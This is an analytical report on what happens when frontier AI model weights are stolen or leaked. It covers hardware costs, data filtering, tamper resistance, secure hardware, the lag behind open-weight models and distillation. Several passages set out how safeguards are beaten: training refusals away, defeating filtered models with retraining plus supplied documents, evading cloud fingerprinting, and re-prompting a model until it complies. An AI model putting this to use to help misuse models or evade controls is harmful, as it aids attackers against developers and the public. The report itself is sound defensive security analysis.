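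NotPetya followed on 27 June, striking Ukraine first and then spreading through the networks of international companies. It looked like ransomware, but most victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya used EternalBlue but also stole passwords, which let it spread to patched computers. By September, the criminals behind Retefe, malware used to steal from online bank accounts, were using EternalBlue too.

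None of these attackers needed to take part in the original theft. North Korean hackers, the Russian military and bank robbers had different goals, but all of them used the same leaked tools. This strongly supports the claim that a public leak arms people who could not have stolen the tools themselves. Who benefits from a theft can also change over time. The Shadow Brokers first tried to sell the tools, but eight months after the group appeared, the tools were free to everyone.

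The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group known as Buckeye had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the public release. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably captured them when the NSA used them in an attack. Buckeye used them quietly against a small number of targets. At least one foreign group had the tools for over a year, but the worldwide outbreak began only when anyone could download them.

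The most important difference between EternalBlue and leaked model weights is that EternalBlue exploited one flaw, which Microsoft could fix. Anyone who installed the March patch was safe from that exploit, even though the code remained on the internet. A leak of weights would be worse in this respect, because no single patch could protect against a model that can find new flaws in many different programs or help with tasks that have nothing to do with software. Even against EternalBlue, the patch was of limited help because so many people failed to install it, and millions of computers were still vulnerable at the end of 2018.

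Other differences make weights less likely to spread than exploits. An exploit is a small program that runs on almost any computer, while a frontier model needs far more hardware. Using an exploit also means sending it to the target, where a skilled defender can capture and copy it, as Buckeye probably did. An attacker who uses a model sends out only the model's output, not the weights. Exploits also lose their value quickly. EternalBlue was losing value by the week once the NSA had warned Microsoft, so the Shadow Brokers gave up little by publishing it. A stolen model would remain mostly as useful even after the developer discovered the theft, so the thief has more reason to keep it private.

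### How far the claim holds

If stolen weights leak publicly, it is nearly true that one theft arms every later attacker, at least in the sense that anyone who wants the weights can get them. That includes people who take up crime or terrorism years later. They still need the means to run the model and to act on what it produces.

If the thief sells the weights, the sale first arms the buyers, who will mostly be attackers with money. Each resale arms more attackers, and if somebody publishes the file, every later attacker can use it. That could take weeks or might never happen. The Shadow Brokers failed to sell their hacking tools and gave them away, but a seller who found a rich and secretive buyer might make only one copy.

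A secret theft by a state arms only the thief at first, and perhaps for years. The defender faces one new opponent, though perhaps a very capable one. This lasts only while the thief has an interest in keeping the weights to itself and can keep them secure, and the NSA's experience suggests that even a leading intelligence agency can fail to secure what it holds. A leak years later would still matter. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that newer models may reduce the value of stolen weights in a contest between countries, but if a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. Defenders can use the years in between to repair software and prepare for the attacks that the model makes possible, but they need to know about the theft. Microsoft could write its patch before EternalBlue became public only because the NSA had noticed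 the theft and told the company about it, and a developer that never discovers the theft of its weights has no such warning.

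## What still limits an attacker who has the weights?

Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, but still has to obtain suitable chips to run the model, get the software working and turn the model's output into an attack. The developer may also have kept certain knowledge out of the model, or locked the weights inside special hardware. The argument against relying on denial depends on none of these obstacles stopping anyone for long. That is close to true for an attacker who needs one copy of the model for one task, but much less true for an attacker who needs thousands of copies.

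### How much hardware one copy needs

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A GPU has to read weights every time the model produces a token, so the model runs at a useful speed only if the weights fit in the GPUs' own fast memory. Engineers call the individual weights parameters, and estimate the memory like this:

memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

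Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Quantising a model, as someone had done to the miqu file, lowers the number of bits per parameter. Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model is handling, and it grows with the length of that text.

The leading American companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret, but Mistral Large 4 is a reasonable stand-in. Mistral published the model's weights in late October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026) and gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). The weights take up 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, or about 0.53 terabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone in GPU memory would take at least eight H200s at 8 bits, or four at 4 bits.

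In practice a holder needs slightly more. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, an online hardware calculator, treats only about 90 per cent of each H200's memory as usable, so the 8-bit version needs nine H200s and the 4-bit version five, with a little room left for working memory. Data-centre GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would want one server for the 4-bit version. Mistral's instructions for the older Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, also specify a single server.

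Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for any one token. A part of the network called a router picks which groups of parameters, or "experts", to use for each one. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. Someone who has the weights and will accept slower answers can keep some of the experts in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, as the hobbyist site CraftRigs explains for a smaller Mistral model.

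Training took far more hardware. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral used 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell GPUs for about two months. A server with eight of those chips would need more than 80 years to do the same work.

### The cost of one copy and of ten thousand

GPU rental prices vary with the provider, the contract and demand. All the costs below are based on an illustrative price of $3 an hour for an H200, and they rise or fall in proportion to it.

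| What the holder runs | GPUs | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy on its own server | 8 | $24 | $17,500 |
| 10,000 copies, each on its own server | 80,000 | $240,000 | $175 million |
| 10,000 tasks at once, 50 to a server | 1,600 | $4,800 | $3.5 million |

The last row is more realistic than the second because one loaded copy can work on many tasks at once, though working memory limits how many. A server with eight H200s has about 490 gigabytes of usable memory left after loading the 4-bit weights. ApX estimates that Large 3 needs 352 kilobytes of working memory per token. If Large 4 needs about as much, the server has room for 1.4 million tokens, or fifty tasks of 28,000 tokens each. Fewer tasks would fit if they were longer. Large 4 can handle a million tokens at once, but one text that long would take up most of the free memory.

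Mistral's prices give a rough check on these figures. It charges $0.70 per million tokens that the model reads and $2.10 per million that it writes. If each of the 10,000 tasks produces 50 tokens a second continuously, together they produce about 1.3 trillion tokens in a month, which would cost $2.8 million at Mistral's price, not far from the $3.5 million in the table.

Any moderately successful criminal group could run a single copy, and an amateur could rent the server for about $1,150 a weekend. Running ten thousand tasks at once would strain the resources of most gangs but not those of a state. Only the largest companies and a few governments could assemble 80,000 GPUs.

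### Which attacks need many copies?

How much computing an attack needs depends on how much of the work must be done separately for each victim. The token counts below are guesses, priced at Mistral's rate for writing, which overstates the cost of tasks that are mostly reading.

| Task | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering one person's laboratory questions, 50 a day for a year | 91 million | $190 |
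| Searching one large program for flaws | 1 billion | $2,100 |
| Talking to a million fraud targets, 20,000 tokens each | 20 billion | $42,000 |
| Running 10,000 agents without a break for a month | 1.3 trillion | $2.8 million |

An attacker needs only one copy of the model when the attack depends on a single piece of hard work that can be reused. WannaCry, an example from before such models existed, spread by itself once its makers had written it. A biological attack also needs little computing. Each experiment in growing a pathogen takes days, and a thousand extra copies of the model would not make the cells divide faster. Even after a leak, this attacker still has to overcome the obstacles of getting a laboratory, materials and skill at the bench.

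An attacker who wants to do a lot of different work quickly has to run many copies of the model. Breaking into thousands of companies in the same week would require this, because the intruder has to adapt to each network's layout. A state that wanted to use the stolen model as a research workforce, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*, would also need a great deal of computing power. Mass fraud takes less computing power than the number of people involved suggests, because the conversations are short.

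A closed frontier model may well cost more to run than Large 4. If it cost ten times as much, the laboratory adviser would still cost under $2,000 a year, while the 10,000 agents would cost $28 million a month. Running costs therefore do little to prevent attacks that need only good advice, but they limit the scale of other attacks for as long as they stay this high.

### Missing software

A thief may also lack the developer's software for running the model. A model spread over eight chips needs a program that divides each calculation among them and combines the results. The program has to match the model's architecture, and if the thief gets one detail wrong, the output may be gibberish. Free programs already run the main open-weight models, and an experienced engineer could probably adapt one if the stolen model has a similar architecture. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp within a week of the LLaMA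 leak, but Meta had described LLaMA's architecture publicly, which made his job easier.

The developer's version may also rely on tools such as web search, a place to run code, and a way to keep notes during long tasks, but free substitutes exist for these too. Missing software would probably delay a competent group by weeks or months, and a hastily adapted program would waste some of the chips' capacity. An amateur might be unable to run the model until somebody else published working software.

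### Does heavier use of inference make theft less valuable?

Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing power to train it or by letting the trained model work longer on each question. A thief gets the training for free but has to pay for every hour the model runs. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift from training to inference (running the trained model) would make stolen weights less valuable.

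Ord imagines that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much inference compute per task. Stealing the weights then saves a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says falls by a factor of about four each year. The thief must still pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone who wanted to use the model as widely as companies use theirs.

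Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending:

effective tenfold increases = tenfold increases in training + 0.7 × tenfold increases in inference

Each tenfold increase in inference counts as about a fivefold increase in training compute, so a hundredfold increase counts as about a 25-fold one. A thief who has the weights but lacks the computing power for the extra inference would have a model that performs as if its developer had used a twenty-fifth of the training compute. The extra inference would also reduce the number of copies that can run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could later run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many.

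The shift to inference scaling would affect some thieves more than others. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, argues that a terrorist group would struggle to pay for much output from an expensive model, and that even a state thief could lose out to a rival with more chips and power. It also points out that relying on inference could make denial harder, because models may have fewer parameters and smaller files are easier to steal. A limit on how fast data can leave a building, like the one in the SL5 draft, delays a theft half as long if the file is half the size.

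One reason not to rely too heavily on Ord's argument is that an attacker can spend unevenly. Ord notes that a user might spend 1,000 times the usual amount on one hard problem and the usual amount on everything else. If a question normally costs a dollar, even a small group can afford $1,000 for its most important question.

Training also continues to improve models. Bengio and colleagues found that extra inference had produced large gains by early 2026, but that training larger models still helped. More recently, Mistral reported that three weeks of further training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 per cent and cut the number of tokens the model wrote by 30 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and it measured the earlier score itself. If they are right, the improvement is in the weights, so anyone who has the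 new file gets a better model that is cheaper to run.

Ord also discusses how a developer can move the benefits of inference into the weights. The developer lets its model work at length on many problems, keeps the best results and trains the next model to produce them directly. Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It searched thousands of continuations before choosing a move, trained its network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process with the improved network. A thief who takes the final weights gets much of what the search discovered without having to repeat the search.

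GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report that makes the same case, says only that inference scaling may "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. That seems about right. Inference scaling makes large operations more expensive and gives whoever has the most chips the advantage in them.

### Can cloud companies refuse stolen weights?

Most attackers don't own a server full of H200s and would have to rent one, so cloud companies might be able to turn them away. After a theft, the developer could give the large providers a fingerprint of the stolen file, a short code computed from its contents. The providers could then search their machines for matching files and close the accounts that held them. No publicly known theft of a frontier model has tested this idea, but it has fairly obvious weaknesses.

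An exact fingerprint fails if the thief changes a single number in the file. Cloud providers could look for a looser match by comparing broad patterns in the weights, or by comparing the model's answers to test questions with the original's. That might catch a copy after light retraining, but heavier retraining, or merging the weights with another model's, would make the copy harder to detect. The provider would also have to inspect or question a model on a customer's rented machine, and its other customers would not welcome that.

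Cloud companies are also starting to offer machines that they cannot look into. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda, recommends wider use of confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts data in memory and blocks access by the rest of the system and the provider's administrators. Developers want this to run closed models on other companies' hardware without exposing the weights. A thief who rents the same service can hide stolen weights from the provider in the same way. Confidential computing does let a machine prove what software it is running, a process called attestation, but that software might be an ordinary program that loads whichever weights the customer supplies.

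A determined thief can also get computing power elsewhere. Some providers ask few questions, some are in countries that would not cooperate, and criminals can hijack a legitimate customer's account. A thief who needs only one server can buy it second-hand and keep it in a back room. But a new customer who wants 1,600 GPUs at short notice attracts attention, and a provider can ask who they are and what the chips are for without inspecting any files. Cloud refusal therefore works best against large operations, which the cost of computing already restrains.

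### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can prepare for theft by making sure the model never learns certain subjects. Removing the model's refusals then doesn't help a thief with those subjects, because the thief has to teach them to the model from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch with and without documents about dangerous biology. The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages so that it could process hundreds of millions of documents with little computation. First, a program searched each document for terms on a list that another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 texts on risky biology. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small language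 model could then identify which of the rest were actually about the dangerous topics. This second stage used an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computation as the training.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had caught, 8.42 per cent of those in the main phase of training. This also removed some harmless biology, because the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

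The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless in themselves but close to knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Always picking the longest answer would get 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

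The researchers then simulated a thief by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models still had little of the knowledge. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Even harmless further training, on Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the rival safeguard in the study, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

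O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour per GPU, and anyone able to do that could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to find. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only a fairly harmless substitute for the real subject. Filtering therefore leaves most criminals and terrorists with a serious problem, but a state with its own weapons scientists could write the missing material itself.

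A thief can also skip retraining and give the model documents that contain the missing facts. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, because they lacked the facts but could still understand biology. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it deals with a forbidden subject, did resist this. But none of the models resisted an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. This weakness may matter less than it appears, because an attacker who can find the right document could often read it without the model's help. But a model that explains and connects hard papers would still be useful to someone with little training.

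Filtering takes little computing power, but it also takes knowledge away from honest users, including people who develop vaccines. As a partial remedy for closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company keep the sensitive documents in a separate database and let the model consult them only when it works for trusted customers. A thief who took only the weights would get a model without that knowledge. It isn't clear how far these results apply to frontier models, which are much larger than the ones in the experiment and may be better at working out missing facts from the remaining training data.

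### Storing the knowledge where the developer can delete it

Filters miss some documents, and a few may be enough to teach a model what the developer wanted to leave out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), from work supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme, tries another approach, called selective gradient masking. The gradient is the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights after each batch of examples. When a batch contains text the developer has labelled dangerous, the method limits those adjustments to a part of the network set aside for the purpose. The developer can later delete that part and keep the rest.

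The labels only need to be roughly right for the method to work. In a test with two languages, one of which stood in for dangerous knowledge, the researchers left some of the target text unlabelled, and very little of it leaked into the rest of the network. In a second test, they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both tests, the method removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other abilities. It also resisted retraining better than methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

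A thief who takes the reduced model faces much the same problem as with a filtered one, but the method offers no protection if they take the complete model. A company that kept both could put the reduced model on its ordinary servers and guard the complete one much more closely. Training with this method takes more computing power to reach the same general ability. The method is also at an early stage, and its tests used models far smaller than frontier models.

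### Training a model to resist retraining

Other researchers have tried to make a finished model hard to retrain. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model to do something harmful, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. If this succeeded, the model would keep its dangerous knowledge, but extracting it would be slow and expensive for a thief.

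Two later evaluations found that TAR, the best-known version, often failed against retraining attacks, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite these evaluations, decided against including TAR in their own comparison because it needs a lot of computing power and is difficult to get right. They report that existing techniques of this sort consistently fail within several hundred training steps, which is a short delay for a thief who already has a server. One likely reason is that the developer can simulate only some of the ways people might retrain a model, while someone who has the weights can keep trying others until one works.

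### Why this does not work well for programming

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked less well for other researchers, who had tried to remove toxic writing to make models safer. Some of the resulting models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. A model that has never read how a particular virus became more infectious is unlikely to guess it, but it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere in its training data.

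Programming is a similar case. A model learns it from enormous amounts of code, along with manuals, mathematics and discussions between programmers, so a developer can't remove the skill by cutting a small set of documents. The developer could leave out texts about hacking, but a model that can analyze how a program works can often find how it might fail, and someone with the weights could give it published examples of attacks. Leaving out programming altogether would ruin the product, since coding is one of the main things customers pay for.

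Even a perfect filter would have trouble separating attack from defence, because the two share skills. Mistral promotes Large 4 as a tool for defenders and reports its score on an index that tests whether models can find, reproduce and repair software flaws. An attacker needs the first two skills. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests in its tests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

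### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

Hardware can protect a model whatever its capabilities, including programming. Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's calculations inside. It takes in questions and returns answers, but has no command for reading out the weights. If somebody tries to open it, it detects the attempt and erases its contents. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU.

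Confidential computing offers a weaker form of the same protection on existing chips, but it relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them might expose the weights. The module would replace them with a single device built for one purpose, which would be easier to check.

If the module worked, a thief who stole one would have at most one working copy of the model, and that copy would stop working if the developer had designed it to need regular permission to run. The thief could not post the weights online or sell them to many buyers, so one theft would no longer make the model available to every later attacker.

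Nobody can buy such a device yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance strong enough to stop leading states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. They suggest a goal of slowing a model down by less than 10 per cent. The developer would also have to design a special chip, replace or supplement its existing GPUs, and find a safe way to update the devices and manage their keys.

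The module would also protect the weights only once they were inside it. During training, the weights change constantly and sit on thousands of ordinary chips, and researchers need to examine and modify them afterwards. Weights stolen before they were put in the module would run on any suitable server. Customers could still copy some of a protected model's abilities through distillation, a problem that Gekker and colleagues regard as unsolved. The module could make this harder by limiting the detail in each answer or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but that would also make it less useful to honest customers.

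## How much does a leak add if similar models spread anyway?

A leaked model works for as long as somebody keeps the file, so the argument against relying on denial treats the damage as permanent. But developers keep publishing stronger models. If one matches the stolen model four months after the leak, later attackers would have had an equally capable model anyway. The danger may then be permanent, but the leak is responsible for only four months of it.

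### Absolute and relative danger

Some of the danger a model poses is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on which models the defenders have. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, it will still be able to in ten years, because the biology will be the same. This danger falls only if something else in the world changes, such as the supply of vaccines or the willingness of laboratories to sell materials to strangers.

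Relative danger is the advantage a model gives attackers over defenders. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to attackers before anyone has run an equally good model over the same code. Once defenders have searched that code with a newer model and fixed the flaws they found, the old model finds less to exploit, even though its abilities haven't changed.

Many attacks involve both kinds of danger. Hacking depends mostly on relative danger, but many organisations never install security patches. Millions of computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue in 2018, for example. An old model can stay dangerous to such targets for years.

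Nevo made much the same distinction when he told Rodriguez and Harris that newer models may reduce the value of stolen weights in a contest between countries, but not for someone who wants to do something terrible. Even in a contest between countries, he thought a theft might bring "years of advantage".

Nevo is right about absolute danger. But it is useful to compare stolen weights with freely available models as well as with the developer's next model, because the attacker might have been able to download something equivalent by then. A terrorist who uses stolen weights in 2030 to get advice that a free model also gives is as dangerous as Nevo feared, but would have been just as dangerous without the theft.

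### What the leak itself is responsible for

The harm that a leak adds is the harm done between the leak and the date when an equivalent model would have been available anyway. Attackers would have done some damage in that time with the models they already had, so only the increase counts:

added harm = (yearly harm with the leaked model − yearly harm without it) × years until an equivalent would have been available

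An open-weight model is equivalent to the leaked one only if it is as useful for the attack in question. If it matches the leaked model on average but its developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their experiments, it does not replace the leaked model for someone who wants to make a pathogen. The leak would then still add harm in biology, even after it stopped adding harm in other areas.

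The date of the theft matters too. Suppose open-weight models reach the level of a closed model four months after its release. If thieves publish the closed model's weights three months after release, they bring the danger forward by one month. If they steal the weights from the developer's machines and publish them three months before release, they bring it forward by seven.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

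The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in one that anyone can download. The research organisation Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from METR, an organisation that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person.

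Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag on the day a model's weights become public by counting back to the first day a closed model on public sale had scored at least as well. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot AI of China published Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December it was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows daily until the next strong release, so measuring it on release day gives the shortest figure.

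For cyberattacks, the most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, likewise found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release but well short of the strongest closed American ones.

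Epoch AI has since produced its own cyber index. The newest result, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best open-weight model, 177 for the best American one |
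| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber lag seems to be slightly longer than the general one, and all of these figures are probably too low. If the best closed score jumps from 300 to 340, an open-weight model that later scores 310 counts as having caught up with the 340-point model, although it is clearly weaker. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, one of which a thief inside the company's network could take.

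These results include no lag figure for biology, and the institute warns against extending its cyber results to other fields. It also warns against assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

For most attackers, an open-weight model is a substitute for a stolen one of the same ability. Safeguards did little to stop the institute's testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so they asked again until it complied.

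### A four-month lag and a ten-year one

Suppose, for illustration, that a public leak of a dangerous model lets attackers do an extra $3 billion of damage a year. Without the leak, a developer might have published an equivalent model four months later, or denial might have held for another ten years.

| How the extra damage changes over time | Added harm, 4-month lag | Added harm, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
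| It stays the same | $1 billion | $30 billion |
| It halves every two years | $0.9 billion | $8.4 billion |
| It halves every year | $0.9 billion | $4.3 billion |

A leaked model does damage at a constant rate if its danger is purely absolute, but at a falling rate if its danger is relative. Ageing barely reduces the total damage over four months but greatly reduces it over ten years. Even if the rate halves every year, the leak does nearly five times as much damage when denial would otherwise have lasted ten years as when it would have lasted four months.

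A single leak therefore does more damage when the rest of a denial strategy is working well, which makes the security of the weakest holder more important. A theft adds little to what is already available if the developer's rivals publish similar models every few months. But if every other developer keeps its weights secure and nobody else can train an equivalent, one careless company can undo years of protection for everyone.

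This is no reason to weaken denial on purpose. In the first row of the table, ten years without a leak prevent $30 billion of damage, while a four-month delay prevents $1 billion. A leak also cannot undo the protection already gained. If it came after six of the ten years, denial would already have prevented $18 billion of damage, and the leak would allow the remaining $12 billion.

A strategy that guards only weights would probably not keep a given level of capability from attackers for ten years. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about four each year. If that continued, a model that costs $400 million to train today would cost about $400,000 in five years, which many criminal groups could afford, though they would also need the skills, data and chips. To keep such a model out of attackers' hands for a decade, governments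 would have to control who trains models as well as who copies them.

The lag may be longer than four months for the most dangerous models. It is this short now because companies choose to publish their weights, and they may choose differently once a model can do serious harm. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its newest flagship, and the Chinese export rules that Ding and Anderson described could make others do the same. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, a November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to about nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Those causes are real, but the nine-month figure is a journalist's projection, and Raschka's figure for early December does not yet support it.

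### Losing a model by degrees

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, weakens a strategy of denial even when no one steals any weights. The most valuable answers include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to distill their models to build competing ones.

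In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused seven developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July.

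Anthropic alleges that Alibaba's operators added to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. It also alleges that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and passed off the replies as Kimi's, which gave Moonshot realistic questions paired with good answers.

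OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. It said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July, linked the campaign to more than 15,000 users, and traced a core group of those users to people connected with Moonshot (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation, and Tom's Hardware reports that several other leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim too. The figures come from the accused firms' competitors, and no court has tested them. Anthropic can see who sends it unusual traffic, so its counts deserve some weight. But it can't see how the answers are used, and the count of 151 million exchanges isn't enough to work out how much of a model's ability came from them and how much from its developer's own research.

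The evidence is weaker still for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In October, The Information cited anonymous sources in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's answers to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The claim remains unverified. IBTimes UK noted that nobody had published server logs, account records or training data to support it, and that none of the three companies had publicly confirmed it.

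Distillation is slower than theft, so a developer that notices it can limit the loss. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic claimed in October that new defences had cut distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. But the company expected distillers to keep looking for ways around the defences, and said that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to do so. If the anonymous sources about Astra are right, the distillers moved on to OpenAI, whose defences they found looser.

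Distillation also copies some abilities better than others, since a student model can learn only from the answers the teacher model gives. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model instead. This may help explain the longer lag in cyber capabilities. The Decoder, reporting on a joint British and American evaluation, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive hacking, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Thieves who had Fable 5's weights could avoid this problem by training away the refusals.

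Anthropic says a model's refusals are unlikely to survive distillation, so the student may have fewer safeguards than its teacher. Distillation therefore slowly spreads the capabilities that denial is meant to contain, even when no one steals the weights. As long as distillation keeps open-weight models close behind, a theft would add less harm, but only because distillation has already done part of that harm. If the new defences work and open-weight models fall further behind, the weights become more valuable to steal.

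### Does a leaked model grow less dangerous with age?

The best closed models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the trend holds, a model leaked at that level would be about 14 points behind the frontier after a year. That is nearly twice the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

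A gap of that size helps defenders only if they use the newer models in time. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by half a year in hacking, but in a controlled test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

The holder of an old model can also do more with it over time without changing its weights, partly because chips improve. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice as much as an H200. If 90 per cent of a chip's memory is usable, as assumed earlier, the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 would fit on three Rubins instead of five H200s. As those chips become common and then available second-hand, more people will be able to afford to run a stolen frontier model.

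Cheaper computing also lets the holder run the model for longer on each problem. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens, its score rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt itself, but an attacker can also retry. A test run on the day of a leak can therefore understate what the same weights will be able to do a few years later.

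Better tools add to this. People keep improving and publishing the programs that let a model work as an agent, and many of them work with older models as well as new ones.

Finally, a holder can train the weights further. Mistral's gains from three extra weeks of training on Large 4 give some idea of what a skilled team can achieve. A thief could also distil a newer model's answers into the stolen one, combining the two ways of getting past denial. OpenAI's researchers found limits to further training when they tried to strengthen gpt-oss. An amateur would probably gain less until somebody else published an improved version.

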